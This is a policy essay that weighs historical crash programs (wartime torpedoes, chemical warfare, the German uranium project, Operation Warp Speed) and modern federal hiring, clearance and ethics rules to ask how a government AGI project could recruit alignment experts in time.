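In July 1915, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels set up the Naval Consulting Board under Thomas Edison. Its members were Edison, his chief engineer, and two delegates from each of eleven technical societies. They first met that October, so the Navy had some of the country's best-known engineers advising it eighteen months before the United States entered the First World War.

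The Naval Consulting Board achieved little during the war. According to the National Park Service, the public sent in about 11,000 suggestions, the board referred 110 to its subcommittees, and only one, a pilot's seat mounted on gimbals, went into production. The armed services rejected all of the 45 or so inventions Edison submitted, according to Monmouth Timeline's *Thomas Edison a man who will not be thwarted*. Congress funded a naval research laboratory in 1916, but Edison and his colleagues disagreed about where to put it, and it did not open until 1923. The Thomas Edison Papers' *Naval Consulting Board* concludes that the board was most successful in serving Daniels's political aims, since Edison's endorsement helped President Wilson win reelection.

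The board's members joined early enough, but they had little money for research and no power to make the Navy adopt anything. The NDRC of 1940, by contrast, could fund work without waiting for the armed forces to request it. The board may also have had the wrong experts, because finding submarines was largely a physics problem and the American Physical Society had no delegates on the board.

Research on poison gas began later and grew much faster. The Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that knew about dangerous gases from coal mines, offered its help in February 1917 and took charge of gas defense when the United States went to war in April. Its director sent three of his first recruits, from a tinplate company, MIT and Johns Hopkins University, to different parts of the country to find more. Within two months, 118 chemists had offered support, according to the history magazine Distillations.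 The *Report to the Secretary of the Interior* says that many of the researchers moved to American University in Washington that September. By July 1918 the effort had 1,900 scientists and technicians. By the end of the war, American plants were making over 140 tons of gas a day, which another Distillations article says was more than Germany, Britain and France made together.

In fifteen months, the chemists assembled about four times as many people as the Radiation Laboratory did in a similar period. But according to the foreword to Brophy, Miles and Cochrane's *The Chemical Warfare Service* (1988), an Army history, the work came too late to influence the outcome of the war. Earlier recruitment might have helped here, because Germany began using gas on a large scale in April 1915, two years before the United States organized its chemists.

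The First World War ended nineteen months after the United States entered it. Nineteen months after Pearl Harbor was July 1943, when Los Alamos was four months old. If the Second World War had ended then, people might now cite the Manhattan Project as an example of recruiting too late.

### Torpedoes designed by insiders and outsiders

The US Navy employed torpedo designers long before the Second World War. From 1923 until shortly before the war, the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, under the Bureau of Ordnance, was the country's only developer and manufacturer of torpedoes. Its Mark 14 submarine torpedo was a slow peacetime development, not a crash program, and work on the torpedo's special exploder began in 1922. Still, it is a useful test of whether a government that already employs specialists will be ready for an emergency.

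When the war began, the torpedoes ran too deep, exploded too early, or hit ships without exploding. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history, each defect hid another. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) recounts that the bureau at first blamed the submarine captains.

The first problem was that the torpedo ran too deep. A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure, but water flowing quickly over its skin lowers the pressure there. The Mark 14's instrument therefore registered too shallow a depth, and the torpedo steered downward. Newport checked the results with a recorder mounted where the pressure was off by almost the same amount. The readings matched, so the engineers thought the torpedo was running correctly, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. In June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through fishing nets and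 found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau criticized the method and did not acknowledge a 10-foot error until August, after the Navy's top admiral intervened.

The magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead under a ship's keel, below its armor. In 1926 Newport used one to sink an old submarine, then ran no more destructive tests of it before the war. In 1939, after some unexplained premature explosions, the bureau brought in an outside physicist for about a week. The physicist found four causes and reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The bureau's chief ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. The exploder was also so secret that the fleet knew nothing of it until 1941.

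The Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to switch off the magnetic feature on their torpedoes in the summer of 1943. This revealed that the contact mechanism often failed on a direct hit, because the impact bent the pins that guided the firing parts. The submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. Submariners reproduced the fault by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, and they and the bureau then fixed it with lighter parts and a stronger spring. The torpedoes worked well by January 1944, more than two years after Pearl Harbor.

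Famous outsiders did not always give useful advice. In *Letter of Albert Einstein to the Lieutenant Stephen Brunauer*, Einstein (1943) proposed an electromagnetic device to explode a torpedo as it passed under a ship, just as the fleet was losing confidence in that approach. He later suggested ways to stop a torpedo from being crushed before it exploded, but Invention & Technology notes that Navy engineers solved the problem by redesigning the firing pin. Most of the people who found the defects were submariners, who were outside the bureau but had been in the Navy for years.

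Outside scientists were more successful with a new weapon. On December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, the NDRC called a meeting at Harvard about a torpedo that could steer toward the sound of a submarine. Harvard and Bell Telephone Laboratories developed competing designs but shared what they learned. Bell alone made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942. Aircraft first used the torpedo, called the Mark 24, to sink a submarine in May 1943, seventeen months after the project began, and it eventually sank 37 submarines, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*.

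The Mark 24's designers had wartime budgets, while Newport had developed the Mark 14 during the Depression, when a torpedo cost about $10,000 and nobody wanted to destroy one in a test. The comparison therefore doesn't show that outsiders are better engineers. The German navy's torpedoes had almost the same faults as the Mark 14. Early specialists also developed Japan's long-range Type 93 torpedo, but the Japanese navy spent heavily on it from the early 1920s, fired it at real target ships, and had a reliable weapon by 1935.

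Isolation probably hurt Newport more than being part of the government did. Newport kept its designs to itself, while the Naval Research Laboratory, which Edison's board had delayed, told the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories about its secret radar work in 1937. A government alignment laboratory could repeat Newport's depth-testing mistake if its tests missed the same problems as the developers' training methods.

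### The German uranium project

Germany had leading nuclear physicists working for its government before the United States did. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium could split. An official of the Reich Research Council gathered a group of physicists in April 1939, six months before Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met. Army Ordnance took over the work around the start of the war, at the urging of Kurt Diebner, a physicist who already advised it. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, soon joined.

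As defenders of early placement would hope, Diebner was in place when the opportunity came, helped start an official program, and became administrative director of the physics institute at its center. Yet the project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, even in its last reactor, built at Haigerloch in southwestern Germany in 1945. In January 1942 the Army had decided that fission would not come in time to affect the war and had begun to hand the work back to the research council. Nine institutes divided the work, and their directors largely set their own goals.

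Many causes other than timing could explain this. The Nazis had driven out Jewish scientists, some of whom later worked on the American bomb, and the armed forces drafted some of the scientists who stayed. German physicists wrongly ruled out ordinary graphite for their reactor and relied on heavy water from Norway, but Allied saboteurs and bombers disrupted the supply. Above all, Germany spent roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent on the bomb. Its factories were short of labor and materials, and later in the war they were heavily bombed.

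The physicists may also have discouraged their own government. Heisenberg later said they had described a bomb as possible but years away, partly because a huge project that produced nothing could have had very unpleasant consequences for them. Historians disagree about how far to trust this account, which helped the physicists by making them look less eager to arm Hitler. If it is even partly true, early experts made a crash program seem unpromising and so influenced whether one began.

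An alignment expert who wanted a government to hold back from building AGI might like similar influence, but it would be harder to get. German officials needed weapons soon, so an estimate of several years gave them a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Officials considering an AGI project would probably hear from AI companies that success was close.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, to speed up the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser and technical leader, had run vaccine research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and joined as a contractor around the time of the launch. An Army general, Gustave Perna, ran operations. Regulators authorized two vaccines for emergency use that December, seven months after the launch.

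The scientific work had started much earlier. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the appearance of MERS in 2012, researchers studied how to make vaccines against coronaviruses. In 2017, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, and university colleagues published a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When Chinese scientists released the new virus's genome in January 2020, NIH and the company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on March 16, two months before Warp Speed existed.

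Slaoui and Perna could therefore concentrate on trials, factories and supplies. Gross and Sampat note that the Manhattan Project explicitly inspired the program, which used some of the same methods. Officials supported several vaccines at once and paid for production before anyone knew which would work. This required billions of dollars and an existing drug industry, neither of which depended on when Slaoui arrived.

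The vaccines that the government supported succeeded at different times. Pfizer and BioNTech, which took an advance order but no federal development money, were first, and Moderna followed a week later. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline delayed theirs after it produced a weak response in older people, and Novavax did not receive US authorization until July 2022. Delivery was also slower than planned. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

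NIH's vaccine center also shows how much a problem's difficulty matters. The government founded it in the late 1990s mainly to develop an HIV vaccine, and there is still no licensed one. The center employed capable scientists years ahead for both HIV and the coronavirus, but the coronavirus was a much easier target. If alignment is more like HIV, having experts in government early may not produce a solution by the time a project needs it.

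### Sorting the programs by timing

The table counts experts as early if they were advising or working for the government before the program launched or the emergency began. For the torpedoes, the emergency is the war in which the navies used them.

| | Worked in time | Failed or came too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts in place early** | Japan's Type 93 torpedo; Warp Speed, if we count NIH's scientists | Naval Consulting Board; Mark 14 torpedo; German uranium project |
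| **Experts recruited late** | Mark 24 torpedo; Warp Speed, if we count Slaoui | American chemical warfare research, 1917–18 |

Having experts early did not guarantee success and was not always necessary for it. The table can't support a broader conclusion, because the seven programs are not a random sample and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the Mark 14 eventually became a good torpedo, and Germany arguably never committed to a crash program that could fail.

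Funding matches the outcomes of these same programs more closely. The Type 93, the Mark 24 and Warp Speed were all well funded and succeeded in time. The Naval Consulting Board, the Mark 14's prewar designers and the German physicists were short of money and did not. The one exception is the chemical warfare effort, which had ample money but still came too late. This pattern may mislead, since governments give more money to projects that already look promising.

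Leadership probably also mattered, but it is hard to judge separately from the outcome. We call Bush's group decisive partly because its projects worked. With at least four other possible causes, seven cases are too few to show whether timing had a large effect, a small one or none.

### What comparative research has found

Gross and Sampat have made the most systematic comparison of these programs. They assembled data on the OSRD's more than 2,500 contracts and compared four of its programs in detail: radar, atomic fission, penicillin and malaria. They found that the OSRD organized each program to suit the problem. It concentrated radar research at MIT because the parts had to work together, but spread malaria research across many institutions because separate laboratories could test different drugs.

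According to their figures, OSRD research had already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists by October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war. Many of them worked under research contracts, so the government did not have to hire them.

Researchers in the malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and helped produce chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war. But the drug that protected American troops during the war was atabrine, a German product already on the market before it began. The wartime scientists established that atabrine was safe and effective. James Conant made a similar point in 1947, when he wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Scientists who join an AGI project late might likewise have time to test and improve existing alignment methods but not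 to invent better ones. That is a reason to fund alignment research early, in universities and companies as well as in government.

*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat 2021) compares the two efforts on choices such as whether officials or researchers should set priorities and how widely to spread the money. It does not measure whether programs did better when their experts arrived earlier.

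Gross and Sampat's findings on the pandemic do point to a problem with placing experts in an established agency. NIH was slow to redirect its research funding to COVID-19, partly because it relied on peer review of projects that scientists proposed themselves. The OSRD had moved faster in 1940 and 1941 because it was new and had few rules to follow. Gross and Sampat suggest preparing emergency contracts at existing agencies, or a separate research agency that the government could activate in a crisis. NIH's vaccine scientists were ready in January 2020 because they were already working on coronaviruses, but colleagues who wanted to start had to wait for grants.

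## Whether a government AI project could hire this way today

In 1940 Lee DuBridge agreed to run the Radiation Laboratory about a day after hearing of the job. If the US government wanted a researcher for a secret AGI project in December 2026, the researcher could decide just as fast, but would then face federal hiring procedures, a background check and conflict-of-interest rules. The access claim depends on how long those steps take and whether the government could skip them if it was in a hurry.

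Ruth is an imaginary recruit, an American citizen who does alignment research at an AI company. She owns stock in the company and expects to receive more each year. Her partner was born abroad. She is willing to start as soon as the project can take her.

### The legal routes into a federal job

For most federal jobs, an agency has to advertise the vacancy and rank the applicants. A hurried project would look for a way around these steps, but LawAI found in its 2025 report on emergency hiring that even the three most promising shortcuts routinely take three to six months.

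The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to an agency for up to two years and keep paying their salary. Ruth can't use this route, because the law excludes companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. A friend of hers at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, probably could. The agency would have to certify METR as eligible, which it can't do until it has a particular person to hire. Other agencies can then rely on the same certification.

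People from any employer can receive an expert appointment, and it can continue indefinitely if they work only when needed. But an expert may not do the work of the agency's regular employees, fill in for missing staff, supervise federal employees or make final decisions on policy. If Ruth joined this way, she could advise the project to delay a training run, but somebody else would have to decide whether to delay it.

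Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to competitive hiring that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) authorizes. One covers any "critical hiring need", and LawAI thinks an agency could use it within days or a couple of weeks in a crisis. The appointment lasts 30 days and can be extended once for another 30, so the project would have to arrange a longer appointment within those two months.

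### Waiting for a clearance

A secret AGI project would probably require a Top Secret clearance and access to certain intelligence that agencies restrict further. LawAI put the wait for both at six months or more, and often a year. A lower-level Secret clearance usually takes several months.

The 2026 figures are not much better. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reported that Top Secret clearances for defense contractors' staff took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. By the spring of 2026, ClearanceJobs reported, the time had risen to 243 days, with 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The time for Secret clearances rose from 156 days to 197 over the same period.

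Official figures look more encouraging, partly because they often cover only the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gave an average of 57 days for Top Secret investigations in early 2026, the fastest in over a decade. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives the council's figure for the whole process across the government as 205 days. None of these numbers deserves much confidence, because a December 2025 audit found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers.

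The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the investigations, hopes AI will speed them up. In June 2026 it described cutting background checks from "months to hours", as DiMolfetta reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). But faster investigations won't help much if the decision still takes four months. In September the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

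A wait of 243 days would take two-thirds of a one-year project. The Radiation Laboratory was sending a radar set to England about that long after the NDRC approved its contract.

Ruth's partner does not disqualify her. Investigators will ask about the partner's citizenship and ties abroad, and would probably ask more about relatives in China than relatives in Canada. Agencies share guidelines on foreign contacts and drug use but apply them differently. Some tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years. That could matter to someone from California, where state law allows cannabis.

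An agency can grant an interim clearance after a first look at the paperwork, which would save Ruth several months. Oppenheimer worked on the bomb for more than a year with an interim clearance. Today some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. Ruth's start date would therefore depend on how much risk the project's leaders were willing and allowed to take.

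### Stock and salary

As a paid expert, Ruth could earn no more than about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates. Top researchers at the leading AI companies can make millions. If Ruth's current pay and stock were worth $1 million a year, she would take a pay cut of about 84 percent.

Her stock is a harder problem than her salary. A federal criminal law bars government employees from taking part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. The law covers stock options and promised shares from the day she receives them, even if she can't sell them yet. She clearly could not help choose which company got the project's main contract. She might also have to stay out of decisions about whether her own company's model was safe, the subject she would know most about.

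She could sell, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly, and she would normally lose the shares she had not yet earned. Tax law lets regular federal employees who must sell for this reason postpone the capital gains tax.

If Ruth expected to work no more than 130 days in a year, the project could make her a special government employee. She could then keep her company salary while the government also paid her. But the criminal law would still apply, and she would be advising on AI systems while on an AI company's payroll. An agency could keep her away from particular files and meetings, but each restriction would make her less useful.

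University physicists had fewer conflicts of interest, because a professor on leave had no stake in the radar industry. The people who ran the NDRC did have conflicts. Karl Compton, for example, was both an NDRC member and the president of MIT when the committee chose MIT for the radar laboratory.

### A recruit who is not a citizen

Suppose the project also wants a Canadian colleague of Ruth's. Only citizens can hold a security clearance. The government can give a foreigner limited access to particular information, up to the Secret level, and a Schedule A exception lets agencies hire foreigners when no qualified citizen is available. Neither would give the Canadian access to the core of a Top Secret project.

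This affects a large part of the field. Non-citizens received 59 percent of the AI doctorates American universities awarded in 2022, according to a White House count cited by LawAI. Under today's rules, the Manhattan Project would have lost some of its leaders, including Enrico Fermi, who was not yet an American citizen when his reactor started in December 1942.

The project could give the Canadian unclassified work, which might include much of the alignment research on existing models. Canada's government could also clear its own citizens and lend them to the project. Britain did this for its mission to Los Alamos, but one of the scientists it cleared, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

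### Hiring the company instead

If the government contracts with Ruth's company, she stays in her job and keeps her salary and stock. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff, although the agency must still prevent the company from gaining an unfair advantage in later contracts.

A government agency can take up to two years to choose a supplier under the normal purchasing rules, but it can usually order more work within weeks under an existing contract. When a need is urgent enough, an official can also skip open competition. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy can also use agreements for research and prototypes that avoid most of the purchasing rules. Building an AGI would probably qualify as research, although negotiating such an agreement from scratch can take longer than negotiating an ordinary contract.

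A full takeover, or a contract covering a whole research division, would bring in Ruth's entire team at once. But everyone who handled secrets would still need a clearance, and the foreign staff could not get one, so the project might have to split teams that had always worked together. Some vetting may happen in advance, because *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directed security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies that may include help with vetting their staff.

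| Route | Open to Ruth? | Wait, apart from clearance | Pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary assignment | No | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Lender and agency can share it | Excludes companies |
| Expert appointment | Yes | Possibly short, but legal reviews can slow it | Up to about $163,000, or none | Cannot make final policy decisions |
| Schedule A, critical need | Yes | Possibly days or weeks | Federal scale | 60 days a year |
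| Contractor | Yes | Weeks under an existing contract, months or more under a new one | Set by the company | Cannot make decisions reserved for officials |
| Takeover of her company | Yes | Depends on the deal | Depends on the deal | Foreign staff cannot get clearances |

Contracting looks like the best route for Ruth and for most of the experts a project would want. The Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos employed most of their scientists this way. But federal rules reserve some decisions for officials, who must have enough expertise to judge a contractor's advice and think of alternatives. An agency with no alignment experts would struggle to do this, just as Robert Gilruth's center struggled to judge advice on reliability, so the project would still need someone like Ruth within the government.

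### What a president or Congress could waive

A president could speed up hiring without Congress, because OPM can create new Schedule A exceptions. Executive orders also set most of the rules for clearances. In January 2025, Trump ordered that White House staff on a list from his counsel immediately receive Top Secret access for up to six months, before their background checks were complete. A president could do the same for an AGI project and could also change the citizenship rule.

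Conflicts of interest are different because the main rule is a criminal statute. An agency can waive it for someone whose stake seems too small to affect their work. Senior advisers have also received waivers, including David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI as a special government employee, in 2025. But agencies decide waivers individually, so ethics lawyers would have to work through hundreds of cases if a project hired a large team directly.

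Only Congress could raise most of the pay limits or let companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Congress gave NASA similar freedom through excepted positions. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to use their existing special hiring and pay authorities, but the limits Congress has set still apply.

Forcing people or companies to join would be harder. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew, was written to let presidents put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, but it excludes employment contracts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A government could therefore put strong pressure on Ruth's company to join, but Ruth could still resign.

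A determined president could probably put Ruth, and perhaps a few dozen people like her, to work within weeks. The access claim is stronger for a project that needs hundreds of federal employees, or whose leaders have only lukewarm White House support.

### Britain's taskforce

Britain provides the closest real test of late recruitment in AI. In 2023 its government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million, to study the risks of the most advanced models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and found that the responsible department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. He reported that by September the taskforce's researchers had a combined 50 years of such experience.

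The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by September 2025 it had 50 technical staff, according to a count by Stephen McAleese. Its job advertisements offered technical staff up to about £145,000, a high salary for the British civil service but much less than leading companies pay.

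Hogarth had a prime minister's backing, a separate budget and an outsider's contacts, a combination much like Ernest Lawrence's at the Radiation Laboratory. The result is evidence that a modern government can attract AI researchers in peacetime. But an AGI project would need far more than a few dozen people who mainly test other organizations' models, and the British institute did not have to move a company's whole research staff into secret work.

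### The American center

The American counterpart has had a harder time. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had just over 20 staff when LawAI described it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The story also reported that staff had left and that the center had stopped publishing its research.

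In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department switched to Chris Fall during the paperwork for new staff. The department thanked Burns and said it had decided on a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration had pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. In November the center's acting director was still the head of its parent institute.

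Faster hiring would not have helped Burns, a qualified outsider whom the department had already chosen before it changed its mind. An AGI project might likewise exclude a researcher from a company the administration distrusts, even if each hiring step took only a day. Early placement would offer little protection, because officials can also dismiss or sideline existing staff.

In October, however, some of the center's officials were about to gain influence. The administration planned to move three of them to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

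Defenders of early placement can fairly cite this, since the three officials were already in government and known to the White House when it wanted technical people nearby. But the move would also take senior staff away from a very small testing center, and critics fear that political pressure will now affect the center's findings. An alignment expert might get closer to the president this way but be less free to report bad news.

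### Experts on call

Ruth could also stay at her company, get a clearance now and join only when the government needed her. An agency or an approved contractor would have to sponsor her for the clearance. LawAI proposes a national reserve that would get clearances for experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, and would then call them up as special government employees. A cheaper version would keep experts on retainer under contracts that agencies sign in advance.

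The idea now has official support. The June memorandum gave OPM 120 days, until October, to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government, but it did not require OPM to have anyone cleared and ready by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* reads the memorandum as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire all the AI experts it would need in a crisis. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also proposes a part-time reserve and a new authority for hiring experts. It says low pay limits, slow hiring and the rules on selling stock keep experts away.

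The direct cost would be small. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 people would cost about $500,000. LawAI suggests two training exercises a year. If each lasted a working week and the reservists earned the top expert rate, their pay would come to about $630,000. Excluding an office, travel and computers, the first year would cost about $1.1 million, roughly a ninth of the American testing center's annual budget.

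Keeping the reserve usable would be harder than paying for it. A contractor who goes more than 24 months without access to secret material needs a new clearance, so reservists would need occasional classified work. Companies might refuse to release their best people in an emergency, when the companies would want those people most. LawAI notes that a university or nonprofit can end a temporary assignment at any time. The 130-day limit suits a short crisis better than an AGI project, since it covers only about half the working days in a year. A reservist who joined a long project full-time would eventually face the problem with stock holdings that the reserve was supposed to avoid.

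The more serious objection is that outsiders can't learn how an agency works. They may not know which official can stop a test, who must sign a contract, or how to word a warning so that a deputy secretary will read it. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to this kind of failure because members arrive with different ideas of their role and who is in charge. Some executives NASA hired from industry had similar trouble.

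Exercises could teach reservists the formal procedures and introduce them to some of the officials, but are less likely to produce the trust that comes from working on the same problems for years. Still, Isidor Rabi helped shape Los Alamos while keeping a job in Massachusetts, so a part-time adviser can have influence if the person in charge wants advice. A few exercises may be enough preparation for an expert who will review a model or design a test, but someone who has to persuade officials to delay a project would need to know those officials much better.

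A reserve also needs people inside government who know whom to call. LawAI's interviewees described federal hiring teams as short-staffed, and LawAI doubts that many hiring managers know enough about AI to judge a researcher quickly. A federal agency could hire someone with that knowledge now, at an ordinary government salary.
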